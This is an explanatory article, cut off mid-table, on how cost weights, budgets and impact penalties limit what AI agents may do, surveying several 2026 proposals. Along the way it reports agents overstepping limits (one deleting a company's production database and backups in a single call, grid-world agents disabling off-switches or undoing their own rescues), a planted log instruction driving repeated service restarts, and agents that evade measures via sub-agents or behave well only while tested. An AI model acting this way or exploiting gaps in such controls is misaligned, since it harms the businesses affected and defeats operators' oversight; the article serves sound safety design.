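# Cost weights on AI agent actions: who sets them and how they are exploited

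## What is a cost weight on an agent's action?

A cost weight is a number that a developer or operator assigns to an AI agent's action to represent how much harm it could do. A program outside the agent adds up the numbers as the agent works and stops it when the total reaches a limit. The idea is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, proposed that computer systems should take risk into account when granting access, but few organisations adopted the proposal. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) revive the idea for agents. They argue that ordinary access rules worked well enough for people because people mostly act in good faith, fear the consequences and work slowly, and that all of these assumptions hold less well for agents.

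An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions. It is usually built around a language model, which can only produce text by itself. To affect anything else, the model writes a request to a tool, such as a database, a mail program or a payment service. The surrounding software passes the request on and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next request. Each request is called a tool call and counts as one action. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the agent's software first gets a list of tools from a server and then calls the ones it needs. The server may leave out tools that the caller's credentials do not cover. An operator can use this list to assign a cost weight to each tool, but the harm depends on how the agent uses the tool, because the same mail program can reach one colleague or every customer.

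Someone sets a weight in advance for each kind of action. A charge is the amount the program takes from the budget for one particular action. In the simplest schemes the two are equal, but they differ when the charge depends on the details of the call. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a fleet of purchasing agents and charges each order 0.52 times its value, a figure chosen so that the loss left after any recovery stays within the charge 95% of the time. A $10,000 order therefore uses $5,200 of the budget, and a $50,000 order uses $26,000.

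The budget, B, is the total of charges that the agent may run up before it must stop or ask a person. If c(a) is the charge for action a, the basic rule for a run of n actions is

c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ B.

Whether the total can exceed the budget depends on when the program checks it. Mohammadi's program checks before each action and refuses any whose charge would push the total over B. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military agents, gives every tool call a score between 0 and 1 and has the agent pause for human re-authorisation once the sum reaches the budget. Taken literally, this rule tests the total after each call, so the last call can push it past the budget. The excess is small in Sahoo's surveillance-drone scenario, where scores are at most 1 and the budget is 5, but it would be much larger if a single action could use up half the budget.

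### A customer-service agent with a budget of 20

Suppose a company's customer-service agent can look up a record (weight 0), edit a draft (1), send an email (4) or delete a record (10). Each customer request has a budget of 20. Each action subtracts its weight from the budget, and the system checks that enough remains before the agent acts. By choosing these weights, the company treats one deletion as equivalent to two and a half emails. The budget allows at most two deletions, or five emails, or twenty edits, and any number of lookups.

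Published tables look similar. *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses weights to rate whole agents by the tools they have. It gives 0.5 to reading internal data, 1.0 to reading from an outside service, 2.5 to a reversible write and 5.0 to an irreversible one such as a wire transfer. In a plain sum, forty tools that only read internal data would weigh as much as four that can wire money, so the paper replaces the plain sum. Giving reads a weight of zero also avoids this problem, but it lets an agent read the whole customer database without using any budget. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), which prices agents' actions the way an insurer prices exposures, doesn't count reads against the main budget but limits them with a separate one.

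In the first of two runs, a customer has two records by mistake and wants one removed. In the second, the customer has three and wants two removed.

| Step | First run | Charge | Total | Second run | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up both records | 0 | 0 | Look up all three records | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Edit a draft | 1 | 1 | Edit a draft | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Email the customer to confirm | 4 | 5 | Email the customer to confirm | 4 | 5 |
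| 4 | Delete the duplicate | 10 | 15 | Delete the first duplicate | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | Edit a draft | 1 | 16 | Delete the second duplicate | 10 | Would be 25: stopped |
| 6 | Email the customer that it is done | 4 | 20 | | | |

The first run finishes with none of its budget left, which the rule permits. In the second, the program stops a deletion that is no more dangerous than the one it had just allowed, even though the customer had asked for both. The budget doesn't take the customer's request into account, so it would have stopped a confused agent that was deleting the wrong records at the same point, after one wrong deletion. This limits how far such a run can go, but it also stops some legitimate runs halfway.

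### Permissions, caps, budgets and rate limits

Operators can restrain an agent in ways other than a cost weight, and these methods are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same refusal. The second deletion in the second run shows how they differ.

| Control | What the program checks | Rule in the example | Second deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Whether the agent may do this kind of thing at all | The agent may delete records | Goes ahead |
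| Per-action cap | The size of this one action | No single charge above 10 | Goes ahead |
| Budget | The total so far plus this action | At most 20 per request | Stopped |
| Rate limit | The total in the current period plus this action | At most 20 per hour | Waits for the next hour |

Du and colleagues' system, RATION, uses the first three side by side. It can restrict an agent to calendar tools for a scheduling task, or limit it to "At most $200 per transfer" or "At most 3 emails sent". An agent that respects the $200 cap can still move $2,000 in ten transfers. In Du and colleagues' example, an attacker plants an instruction in a log file that leads an agent to restart a service over and over. The agent is allowed to restart the service, and each restart passes the check, yet the service stays down. Mohammadi similarly writes that access control decides whether an action is allowed, while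 a budget can deny an allowed action because of the total.

A simple count can also be a budget of this sort. Among other quantities, RATION tracks the number of calls that modify data or involve a third party. This in effect gives each such call a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so an email and a deletion weigh the same.

A budget and a rate limit are more alike than they look in the table. A limit of 20 units an hour would let the customer-service agent delete two records every hour, or 48 in a day. But deletions can also add up under a budget that resets with each customer request, since a hundred requests in a day would allow 200 deletions. Mohammadi's budgets also refill, after a period that the budget's owner chooses. The owner must trade off containing sudden bursts, which calls for a short period, against containing slow campaigns, which calls for a long one. A figure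 for B therefore means little unless the stretch of work it covers is also specified.

### Spending and impact

Most operators already know budgets as limits on spending. Companies that sell access to language models bill by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, and a long run can use many tokens. Microsoft describes a tool for controlling this cost, TokenOps, which multiplies the input and output tokens in each model call by their respective prices and adds up the results for the whole run. It can halt the run when the total reaches a cap. In Microsoft's tests, runs without such control cost 6.8 cents on average, a figure that doesn't show whether a run deleted anything.

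Counting tool calls ties the budget only slightly more closely to the outside world. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), which is typical of research on agents that must economise, counts each successful tool call as 1 and each failed call as 0, and tracks output tokens separately. This suits its purpose of getting the most correct answers out of limited resources. As a safety limit, however, it would let the customer-service agent delete twenty records whenever it allowed twenty lookups.

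*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of what agents cost to run, attaches three independent entries to every event in a run: the resources it consumes, the money it costs and the risk it creates. Resource use alone does not determine the bill, because prices differ between deployments. An event that uses few tokens can still be risky, because a mistaken write or deletion can do disproportionate harm. In a made-up example from the survey, a long-winded reasoning step produces a lot of text at no risk, while a short correction to a file produces little text at medium risk.

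The survey also writes the cost of a whole run as the sum of the costs of its events, and requires that sum to stay within a budget. Tokens and money can be added directly, but the survey's record format describes risk with five labels, from "none" to "irreversible", which can't be. Before a limit on the total can be applied, someone has to set cost weights, which specify how many "medium" events equal one "high" event.

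The number of tokens an action uses can be a very poor guide to the harm it does. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, a blog post from June 2026, compares a 100-token call that deletes a customer record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that affect nothing outside the model. In a real case from April 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups stored with it. The founder's account, in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, reproduces the call, a short web request with one instruction to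 delete a storage volume.

Railway later recovered the data and widened a policy that delays deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The same call now does much less damage if someone notices in time, although its token count has not changed. Its exposure, meaning the loss that could remain after people reverse whatever they can, has fallen, so a weight that was right before the new policy would now be too high. A weight is a forecast attached to an action in advance, whereas an impact measure scores the resulting change in the world.

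Spending caps also tend to be checked at the wrong time. The tianpan.co post describes a common setup where the software checks the budget between calls to the model. If one reply contains three tool calls, all three run before the next check. The post proposes a separate account for actions, with its own check. An agent that has used 99% of its tokens could then still run a harmless search, and an agent with tokens to spare could have its next email blocked.

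### When the budget runs out

The simplest response to a call that would break a limit the user stated is to refuse it. RATION blocks the call and shows the agent which rule it broke. The agent can then look for another way to finish the task or give up. Refusal can stop a task at an awkward point. In the second run, the customer now has two records instead of one, and the agent has 5 units left, just enough to draft and send an email explaining the problem.

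RATION enforces some of its limits less strictly. For thresholds that it estimates from past runs, it holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 20 would become 30 after one intervention and 45 after the next. This interrupts an agent that has picked up a malicious instruction, and in Du and colleagues' worked example the agent drops the planted task. But there is no firm ceiling on the total, because the threshold rises each time the agent persists.

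A second response is to replace the action with a smaller one. In Chen's system, a change to existing data becomes a dry run, which records what would have changed and leaves the data alone. A deletion becomes a log entry recording that the agent proposed it, and a large refund becomes a draft for a person to approve. The customer-service agent's second deletion would go into the log, where an employee could find it and carry it out. Before TokenOps halts a run, it also tries milder steps, such as switching to a cheaper model or shortening the prompt. These lower the bill, but a cheaper model can still delete a record.

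The third is to ask a person. Chen's system does this for emails to customers, because the company cannot take back an email sent to someone outside. Sahoo's does it for every action once the budget is gone. It also requires agents to present their planned calls and the projected total beforehand, so that the question need not come as a surprise mid-task, and it alerts the operator when less than 30% of the budget remains. The customer-service agent would have set off that alert in both runs, since the first deletion left it with 25%.

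If the person approves the action, the risk accounting has to reflect it. Mohammadi leaves B unchanged and charges the approved action to a separate allocation, which auditors can inspect. Raising B would be easier, but the record would no longer distinguish risk that the budget allowed from risk that someone accepted as an exception. He also limits how fast people can grant exceptions, because an approver who says yes to everything would effectively remove the agent's budget.

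## Why price actions instead of measuring what they do to the world?

An operator who wants to limit an agent's effects on the world could try to measure them directly, and researchers tried this first. An impact measure compares the world after an agent acts with the world as it would otherwise have been, and scores the difference. A deletion would score low if a backup existed and high if none did, and nobody would have to list the dangerous actions in advance. But the scoring program needs information about the state of the world that it mostly can't get outside small simulations.

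### Relative reachability

Most of the work on impact measures comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward usually covers the task and nothing else, so an agent that earns it for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase on the shortest path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty at every step:

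total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets how much that difference matters. The formula uses a penalty instead of a ban because some tasks need irreversible steps. The reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but saving a few seconds should not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

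Their measure of difference, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where N is the number of possible states and the sum runs over all of them. R(s; x) is 1 if the world is already in state x and 0 if the agent can never bring it there. In the discounted version, it falls with the number of steps the agent needs. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains do not offset losses. If an action puts 40 of 100 fully reachable states permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. An older measure checked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, and so gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

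Measuring an agent's effect on the world also requires a baseline to compare against, and a poor choice can cause bad behavior. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the meal would have changed the world. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems, but it fails in other cases. If a car on a winding road would crash when its driver does nothing, an agent driving it is not penalized for spilling the coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

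With this last baseline, relative reachability performed well in all three main test grids. But Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states and used a perfect simulator to work out the baseline. They write that the exact measure is intractable in anything more complex than a grid world. A world with a million states has a trillion ordered pairs of states.

### Attainable utility preservation

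Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the program learns how well the agent could do on each of them. The penalty for an action is the total change in these prospects compared with doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent trains on

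R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the agent's prospects if it does nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 after doing nothing and 7 and 8 after the action. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper, the agent loses about 0.21 of reward.

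Turner and colleagues reasoned that broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably also preserve whatever its designer really wanted. Unlike relative reachability, their measure penalises gains in that ability as well as losses. They wanted it to penalise an agent for avoiding shutdown, which improves the agent's prospects on almost every goal.

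Tests of the method used five grid worlds, with hazards such as a crate that the agent could wedge in a corner. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The version that learned without a model of its world still disabled its off-switch, because comparing only one step ahead left out most of the later effect.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a side-effect penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, after earlier tests in grids with dozens. It measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells that its task reward ignored. In a task where new cells appeared at random, an agent trained with the penalty caused 39% as many side effects as one trained without it and earned 11% more reward. In a task that involved removing red cells, the penalty reduced side effects by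 only a quarter.

SafeLife is still a game with fixed rules. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have since adapted the penalty to language-model agents by using scores from overseers and adjusting λ as the agent runs. They consider the method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied such agents' side effects during evaluation, for instance by having a second language model imitate the tools so that a risky call does no damage.

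### The numbers inside an impact measure

Measuring impact does not get rid of numbers that someone sets by hand. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field that also covers how an agent can evade some measures by creating sub-agents, write both measures as a single weighted sum:

d(s; s′) = Σᵣ wᵣ × f(Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s))

Vᵣ is how well the agent can do on goal r, f determines whether gains count, and wᵣ is the weight on that goal. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment that shows why the weights matter. An AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing everyone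 alive would be trivial compared with that shift.

The strength of the penalty, λ, is another such number. In the 2019 grids, no agent with λ above 1 ever reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode and removed all prospect of auxiliary reward, so the penalty divided by its scale was 1. Weighting that by λ reduced the agent's reward from 1 to 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues normally raised λ to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

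A designer can also choose the unit of impact. *Conservative Agency* allows scaling by the penalty of "some mild action" instead of by the agent's total prospects. In a version Turner has described, the program estimates the impact of switching on a device that makes one paperclip, treats that as one unit, and divides the impact of every plan by N units. Utility in this version runs only from 0 to 1, so any plan with a total impact above N units comes out worse than doing nothing. N is in effect a budget in which making a paperclip has a weight of 1.

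Turner has also argued that four numbers are enough to set the strength of the penalty safely at the first attempt. Let the agent choose the plan with the highest value of

utility − impact / R

so that a larger R makes it more daring. The designer needs a lower bound on the impact of any catastrophe, an upper bound on the impact of reasonable plans, and the lowest and highest utility that count as satisfactory. Say these are 10, 1, 0.4 and 0.7. While R is below 10, a catastrophic plan loses more than 1 to the penalty, so the agent would rather do nothing. Once R passes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, a reasonable plan with utility 0.7 loses less than 0.3 and beats every plan worth 0.4 or less. A designer who starts low and raises R slowly will get satisfactory work by about 3.3 and will have a threefold margin before a catastrophe can win.

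This depends on an impact measure that already assigns much more impact to catastrophes than to reasonable plans, and on correct bounds. Turner accepts that people will have to estimate the ratio between them informally. The margin is also relative, so someone has to choose a starting value for R. Turner suggests the impact of one paperclip.

If the designer sets a hard limit on impact instead of a penalty, the utility figures no longer matter. Any limit from 1 to just under 10 allows the reasonable plans and rules out the catastrophic ones. A budget of cost weights works the same way if the weights of the actions in each catastrophic run add up to more than the budget.

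### Osogami's limit on autonomous actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in, instead of measuring what those actions do to the world. The paper is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. Existing rules often go by the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Osogami argues that training thresholds miss agents whose abilities come from reasoning while they run. Computation at that stage is hard to count because agents can store results for later, work in parallel or keep learning.

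Actions are easier to count than their effects. In the standard theory, the next state of the world depends on the current state and the current action, so the state after T steps depends on the starting state, s₀, and the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1}. Nobody can fully observe s₀ in an open environment, or list the features that would give warning of a catastrophe. But the developers know which actions they gave the agent, and the agent can record the ones it takes. Osogami therefore leaves s₀ out and asks whether a sequence of actions is safe in every starting state that would normally occur without the agent.

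The paper calls a sequence "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Developers exclude any action that could cause a catastrophe by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
2. Experience provides enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable.
3. Such a sequence leaves the world in a state from which any one further action is still acceptable.
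4. Sequences of T actions are therefore acceptable, and the agent may take T actions by itself.
5. If a period of use at T goes well enough, T becomes strongly acceptable and the limit can rise again.

Osogami's two key assumptions are that no single action taken from a strongly acceptable state leads to catastrophe, and that the shorter sequence is strongly acceptable and ends in such a state. An agent that reaches its limit before finishing can consult a person and continue under close supervision.

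Someone also has to decide which actions count. Osogami suggests counting those with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software and dealings with people or machines, and ignoring individual tokens and internal reasoning. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents' actions, uses a narrower rule. An action counts only if it changes what is likely to happen to a designated outside component, such as a ledger or a database, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot undo the change freely and at once. Sending an email counts under both rules, but looking up a record through an outside service counts only under Osogami's, because the lookup changes nothing.

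When several agents share a job, a single sequence can't describe their actions, because one agent may hand its results to another and both then carry on. Osogami represents the actions as a tree, or more generally a graph, and applies the same rule, that graphs of size N are acceptable once all graphs of size N − 1 are strongly acceptable. Two agents that each take 500 actions on a joint task have therefore used 1,000. A central controller can keep this count, but agents without one have to report their actions to each other. The paper has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

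Under one possible regulatory scheme, a developer or deployer would file three things:

- the set of actions that the agent may take autonomously
- the longest sequence allowed before a person must intervene, with an explanation of how to measure length
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as test results and operating history

A regulator would review the filing and decide whether to allow deployment. Limits would vary by type of agent, since one that controls physical equipment poses different risks from one that generates images and text. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for developers who evade the rules, but lists how to make an agent halt reliably as an open question. A program outside the agent, like those that enforce cost budgets, could enforce the limit without relying on the agent to stop itself.

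### Does safety at T − 1 support safety at T?

Suppose a company's only database has failed, leaving thirty backups. An agent can delete any of them, and each deletion does almost no harm while another copy remains. The data survives any 29 deletions, but the thirtieth destroys it. Nobody could predict that loss from the results of earlier deletions without also checking how many copies were left.

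The paper's appendix shows where the argument fails. It assumes an unknown function g₀ that is zero or less for acceptable sequences and satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that its values for two sequences differ by no more than the distance between them. A sequence is strongly acceptable if every sequence within a distance ε of it is acceptable. In Osogami's example, distance is the difference in length and ε is 1, so if all sequences of 29 actions are strongly acceptable, all sequences of 30 are acceptable by definition. The same is true of any step from T − 1 to T, so the argument depends on whether the shorter sequences are in fact strongly acceptable.

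The evidence for the label is weaker than the definition requires. Osogami suggests, for example, that an agent might qualify by showing no symptoms of unacceptable behaviour for a certain period. In the backup case, this would show that 29 deletions are acceptable, but not that they are strongly acceptable. The operator could find out by counting the remaining backups, but that means observing the state of the world, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

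Using length as the distance also puts any two sequences of equal length at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition, read literally, gives them the same value of g₀. Twenty lookups would be rated as safe as twenty deletions. One repair is to let g₀ describe the worst sequence of each length, but then the evidence has to cover that sequence. An agent with four kinds of action has about a million possible sequences of ten, and its operators will see only those it happens to choose. Osogami also warns that advanced agents may recognise tests, or behave well until a set date, which would make a clean record less informative.

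Osogami describes mathematical guarantees of this kind as design principles, notes that aviation and nuclear power still have accidents despite strict rules, and leaves the argument's two assumptions to empirical testing. Raising a limit gradually is a sensible way to find harm that builds up visibly, because early signs appear before the worst of it. It protects much less against harm that appears suddenly once a threshold is crossed, and many of the catastrophes that concern Osogami could be of that kind.

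### Is length a fair proxy for risk?

Osogami concedes that length is not a direct proxy for risk, and argues only that a longer sequence lets an agent bring about more outcomes, including more dangerous ones. This is plausible for agents in general but doesn't help much in judging a particular run. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with one call, so even a limit of one action would not have stopped it. A research agent might make a thousand searches without changing anything.

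Osogami would answer the PocketOS case by saying that the agent should never have had that call available. Osogami accepts that the argument fails for arbitrary sets of actions, and adds that an agent is not fit for deployment if its set of actions is too open-ended for anyone to ensure each one is safe. This is consistent, but it leaves much of the hard work to the developers. The paper's examples of acceptable actions include using an external tool through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, and the PocketOS deletion was such a call. To exclude it, the developers would have had to check the details of each call as well as its type.

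Developers would also have to consider the state of the world in which an action is taken. Osogami requires each action to be acceptable "individually, at normal states", and deleting a storage volume, for example, is acceptable only if a separate copy exists. Developers can make this judgement in advance for ordinary conditions, without watching the world as the agent runs. That is feasible for a customer-service agent with four tools, but for an agent that can run any command on a computer, checking the individual actions may be harder than limiting their number.

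### From counting actions to weighting them

A count treats all counted actions alike, so a company that wanted to limit its customer-service agent to two deletions would have to limit it to two counted actions of any kind. Even if lookups didn't count, the agent would have to stop after drafting and sending one email. The weights in the earlier example also allow at most two deletions, but they leave far more room for harmless work. Weights help most with harmful but not catastrophic actions, which Osogami's simplest scheme counts the same as harmless ones.

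Fixed weights do not solve the problem of thresholds, because adding them up assumes that harm adds up too. With a weight of 10 per deletion, removing all thirty backups carries a total penalty of 300, and the last deletion is penalized no more than the first, even though it destroys the only remaining copy. A weight that reflected that loss would penalize the other 29 deletions far too heavily.

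Weighting actions, unlike counting them, also requires someone to judge, for example, how many emails are as bad as one deletion. An email can expose a customer's private details and a deletion can lose the company's records, and these harms have no natural common unit.

Some systems still use part of the older approach and check the state of the world where software can observe it. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls by how far someone could undo them. A call with an exact inverse gets a weight written into its annotation, and a call that people can only compensate for gets that weight reduced by an assigned loss. Calls with external side effects get zero. For calls that are reversible only within some bound, the program checks a snapshot of the current state and gives zero if the bound no longer holds. A fixed weight has no such check, so whoever sets the weight for deletions has to allow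 in advance for those with and without a backup.

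## How are the weights worked out?

Designers mostly start from judgements about kinds of action and turn those judgements into numbers. The most direct method would be to look up what similar actions have cost in the past, as an insurer does with house fires, but no such record exists yet for AI agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, had no closed insurance claims to work from, so they checked the scale of their loss estimates against 31 public cases from neighbouring fields, including an $812 dispute over a fare policy that Air Canada's chatbot misstated and the $2.3 billion cyberattack on Change Healthcare.

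### Three tiers: 0, 1 and 4

The simplest method sorts tools into ordered tiers and gives each tier a number. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use three:

| Tier | Weight | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | Reading, and work that stays within the agent's own working state | Search, read, summarise |
| Medium | 1 | Reversible or small changes to the user's own data | Create a draft, move a file, update a calendar event |
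| High | 4 | Anything irreversible, visible to outsiders or transferring value | Send an email, delete a file, transfer funds |

Borderline tools go in the higher tier. Iyer and Babu reason that rating a tool too high only adds an authorisation step, while rating it too low could expose a dangerous tool. In a budget, rating a tool too high also means each use takes more from the total than it should.

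Their system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, uses the weights to choose a plan and keeps no running budget. It searches for sequences of tools that would reach the goal, scores each sequence, and shows the agent only the next step of the cheapest one. It also hides medium- and high-risk tools until a trusted step, such as confirming the recipient of an email, has authorised them. Every step costs 1, so the formula is

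score = number of steps + λ × sum of the risk weights

where λ sets how much risk matters. At the default of λ = 2, a low-risk step scores 1, a medium-risk step 3 and a high-risk step 9.

### How many reversible steps equal one irreversible one?

Suppose an agent can reach its goal with one high-risk action or with n medium-risk actions. The first path scores 1 + 4λ and the second scores n(1 + λ), so the irreversible path is cheaper when

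n > (1 + 4λ) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 2 the right-hand side is 3. Lower scores are better, and the irreversible action scores 9. Two reversible steps score better at 6, three tie at 9, and four score worse at 12. An agent clearing a folder of four files therefore scores worse if it moves them one by one to an archive than if it deletes the folder in one call.

Raising λ, the risk setting, does little to make the agent choose reversible steps over an irreversible one. One irreversible step scores the same as 2 reversible steps at λ = 0.5, 3 at λ = 2 and 3.4 at λ = 4. This breakeven never reaches 4, because four reversible steps score 4 + 4λ, which is always more than the 1 + 4λ for one irreversible step. An operator therefore can't get the agent to take four reversible steps instead of one irreversible step by raising λ.

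Iyer and Babu give a more reassuring figure. They calculate that any λ of at least 1.25 favours a safe path even if it is five steps longer, using

λ = (length of safe path − length of risky path) / 4

This formula gives the safe path no risk weight, so it holds only if every step on that path is low-risk. At λ = 2, for example, eight reads have a lower total cost weight than one irreversible action. If the safe path includes m medium-risk steps, the divisor falls from 4 to 4 − m, and at m = 4 no value of λ is large enough to favor the safe path.

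### Do only the order and the gap matter?

Iyer and Babu write that the high-risk weight need not be exactly 4, provided the tiers stay in order and the gap between medium and high is large enough. They describe 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two medium-risk ones, but 3 also does this. They add that 3 or 5 would give the same results if λ were adjusted to compensate, because the high weight and λ enter only as a product.

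This is true only when every step on the alternative path is low-risk, because λ also multiplies the weight of medium-risk steps. The table compares one high-risk action with three medium-risk ones, keeping the product of λ and the high weight at 8.

| High weight | λ | One high-risk action | Three medium-risk actions | Cheaper path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.67 | 9 | 11 | Irreversible |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
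| 5 | 1.6 | 9 | 7.8 | Reversible |

Choosing a weight of 3, 4 or 5 can therefore determine whether the agent deletes something. The effect is more direct with a budget, because a budget of 12 allows four high-risk actions at a weight of 3, three at 4 and two at 5.

Iyer and Babu's tests were unlikely to reveal this. With every tool exposed, the 26 medium- or high-risk tools had a combined weight of 95, which implies that 23 were high-risk and only 3 medium-risk. The authorisation rule blocks planted instructions to use high-risk tools whatever the weights are, and it blocked all of them at every λ tested. Changing λ affected only the share of tasks the agent finished, which rose from 89% at λ = 0.5 to 100% at λ = 1 and above. These results support the authorisation rule, but they don't show that one deletion is as bad as four edits.

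### A graded table

Three tiers give the same weight to sending an email and wiping a disk. Xu and colleagues, whose aim is to price insurance for agents' mistakes, use a finer scale for how hard an action is to undo:

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Read, search or dry run | 0.00 |
| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Database insert with rollback | 0.20 |
| API call that has no further effect if repeated | 0.25 |
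| API call that has a new effect each time | 0.55 |
| Write to an unversioned file | 0.60 |
| Reversible shell command | 0.65 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Message to someone outside, such as an email | 0.80 |
| Payment that has gone through | 0.90 |
| Shell command that destroys data | 0.95 |
| Deletion or wipe that nobody can reverse | 1.00 |

These are defaults, and Xu and colleagues tell operators to override them where backups, transaction logs or approval steps change what people can undo. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for instance, would lower the rating for deleting a storage volume from 1.00 to 0.70. Some of the ordering is debatable. Overwriting an unversioned file can permanently destroy its contents, yet it gets a lower rating than a reversible deletion.

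The irreversibility rating, α, then multiplies a weighted sum of four other ratings:

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

Here β is the blast radius, based on the logarithm of the number of things affected, and σ is a function that squeezes it to below 1. The others are uncertainty (γ), timing within the run (δ) and attribution (ε), meaning how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused the loss. The weights depend on the domain:

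| Rating | Financial | Coding | Document | Web and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Timing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Attribution | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In one worked example, a coding agent runs a migration that overwrites records in a live database. Its score is

0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62

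The agent's earlier edit to a source file scores 0.08, and its reads score 0 because α is 0.

The formula suits an insurer better than an operator who wants to limit harm. Attribution matters to an insurer because someone has to prove a claim, but counting it lowers the score for harm that nobody can trace to the agent. The size of the damage has little influence because β is never negative, which keeps σ(β) between 0.5 and 1. If the migration had overwritten every database the company owned, its score would have risen from 0.62 to 0.72 at most. The algorithm also rates later steps higher, which conflicts with the annotation guide's rule of giving more weight to early irreversible actions.

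Xu and colleagues account for money at a later stage, when they combine the scores for a whole run with the value of the customer's assets. That value averages $2,000 for a customer who mostly delegates lookups and $250,000 for a financial-operations customer, so the same action can produce very different expected losses.

A simulation tested the ratings by removing one at a time. Without irreversibility, the correlation between the ranking of runs by score and their ranking by true probability of failure fell from 0.948 to 0.751, the largest drop for any rating. With only irreversibility and blast radius, the correlation was still 0.921. But the simulation generated each run's irreversibility ratings from its probability of failure, with some noise, rather than taking them from the table, so the result doesn't show whether 0.80 is right for an email.

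Real data gave weaker support. On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, the score ranked a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple model trained on which tools each run had used did so 66% of the time. A failed coding task is also a rough stand-in for a loss. In a sensitivity analysis, Xu and colleagues repeated their comparisons 500 times with altered loss sizes, review costs and classifications of dangerous tools. They do not list the irreversibility ratings among the altered inputs.

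### Seven classes from yes-or-no properties

Chen derives an action's class from its properties. The program goes through the tests below in order and stops at the first that applies.

| Order | Test | Class | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it bind an outside party? | External commitment | Yes |
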